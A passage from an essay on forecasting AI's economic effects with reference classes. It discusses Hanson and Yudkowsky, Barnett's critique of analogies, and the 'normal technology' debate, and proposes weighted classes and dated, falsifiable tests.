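Hanson and Yudkowsky both want forecasts to rest on a mechanism, so they disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Hanson also requires the mechanism to have worked on past cases, which is a fair demand and can be met one part at a time. The bottleneck formula, for example, fits the gap between code and finished programs, and economists can fit the feedback equation to the history of computer chips. Nobody can test the combination in which machines do all the research against past cases, because it has never happened. Yudkowsky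 is right that Hanson's rule would forbid any forecast about that situation until it was too late to be useful. Still, a mechanism with tested parts deserves more trust than one whose parts are all untested.

Matthew Barnett went further in a 2024 essay, *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies*. He argues that comparing AI to an alien species arriving on Earth gives listeners the impression that somebody has a worked-out model of how AI will behave. Unlike AI, aliens would not have learned from human writing, and nobody could have trained them or examined their insides before they landed. One could as easily compare AI to children or pets and feel reassured. Barnett accepts that an analogy can help explain an idea to a newcomer, but he objects to using it as evidence. He is right about single analogies chosen for their effect. His objection has less force when someone identifies the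 mechanism behind a comparison and checks whether AI has it.

### Is "AI is different" a testable claim?

Sceptics make the opposite complaint about people who reject every comparison, which is that their position fits every outcome and so gives no guidance. If AI has changed little so far, people who reject every comparison can say that it is not yet capable enough, and they can say the same if it continues to change little.

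The best reply is to say what people would observe if AI did differ in kind. The assertion that "AI needs no human operator" can be tested if it comes with a prediction, for instance that by some date insurers will settle most claims without any human work, and that claims settled per employee will rise without limit as insurers buy more computing. If staff still limit the number of claims settled after that date, the assertion was wrong or at least early.

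The sceptics' own position has the same weakness. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the thought experiment about the word "vehicle", separates the invention of new methods from the building of products and from the slow process by which people and institutions change how they work. They argue that this last step can only go so fast, above all where mistakes are dangerous, and give the example of a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They expect the economic effects to take decades. But they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so nearly any outcome short of an explosion would fit their position.

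The main alternative in 2025 was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI automates AI research and far surpasses people within a few years. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the same team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, as doctors and lawyers who consult chatbots on their own already do, and that slow institutions do little to hold back AI research inside AI companies. An AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does would also require much less reorganisation than a motor did, because the firm would already have a place for it.

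The evidence since then supports each side on the point it cared about most. AI has improved very fast and does a growing share of the work at the companies that make it, while Carollo and colleagues find that most other firms use it lightly or not at all. Later in 2025, members of both sides agreed in a joint statement that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built general AI in a strong sense, and that such AI, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. The two sides therefore disagree more about how long AI will resemble past technologies than about which ones it resembles.

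### Using several classes at once

A forecaster can use different reference classes to estimate different quantities. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates the size of the effect using Acemoglu's task method with newer inputs, and the speed of adoption using earlier technologies such as cloud computing. This is sensible because the history of cloud computing helps estimate how fast firms adopt internet services, but is little help in estimating how much AI saves on a task.

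When several classes are relevant, the forecaster can weight them by how closely their mechanisms resemble AI's. For example, a forecast of how much AI will add to annual growth in output per hour might draw on three classes. Information technology, which added 0.8 percentage points a year, gets half the weight because it also consisted of cheap programs for office work. Electricity (1.3) gets 30% because firms had to reorganise before they gained much. Steam at its height (0.4) gets 20%. The weighted average is about 0.9. These weights are invented, but writing them down lets other people see which changes would give a different answer.

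One can also test a reference class on a case whose outcome is known. A forecaster in 1990 who used electricity's 1.3 points to predict the effect of computers would have correctly expected a delayed surge but overestimated its size, which was 0.8 points. A single test can't establish much, but it is a reason not to treat the larger number as the safer estimate.

The weighted average leaves out outcomes that none of the classes contains. Suppose the same forecaster sees a 5% chance that AI is different in kind and will add 10 points a year. The average rises from 0.9 to about 1.3, although the most likely outcome hasn't changed. A forecaster who publishes only the average will seem to predict a boom like electricity's, when they expect something smaller and allow for something vastly larger. It is better to report the estimate based on the classes and the 5% chance separately.

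Finally, the forecaster should decide in advance what would remove a case from the class:

| Past case | Mechanism AI is supposed to share | Observation that would remove the case |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | Firms gain little until they reorganise | Firms that only hand out AI tools gain as much as firms that reorganise |
| Older software | People do the remaining steps at their old speed | Finished programs multiply as fast as code does |
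| Microscope | Experiments still supply the observations | Drug discovery speeds up greatly without more experiments |

Each of these needs a number and a date before it can settle anything. For software, a possible test is that the comparison fails if releases have grown at least 80% as much as commits by the end of 2028. In the study of GitHub, releases had grown about a sixth as much as commits, so the comparison holds for now.

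Moll and Imas have similarly bet money that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If they lose, the reference classes that gave single-digit forecasts will have failed badly. A win would rule out only the most extreme forecasts, because they would win whether growth was 2% or 12%.
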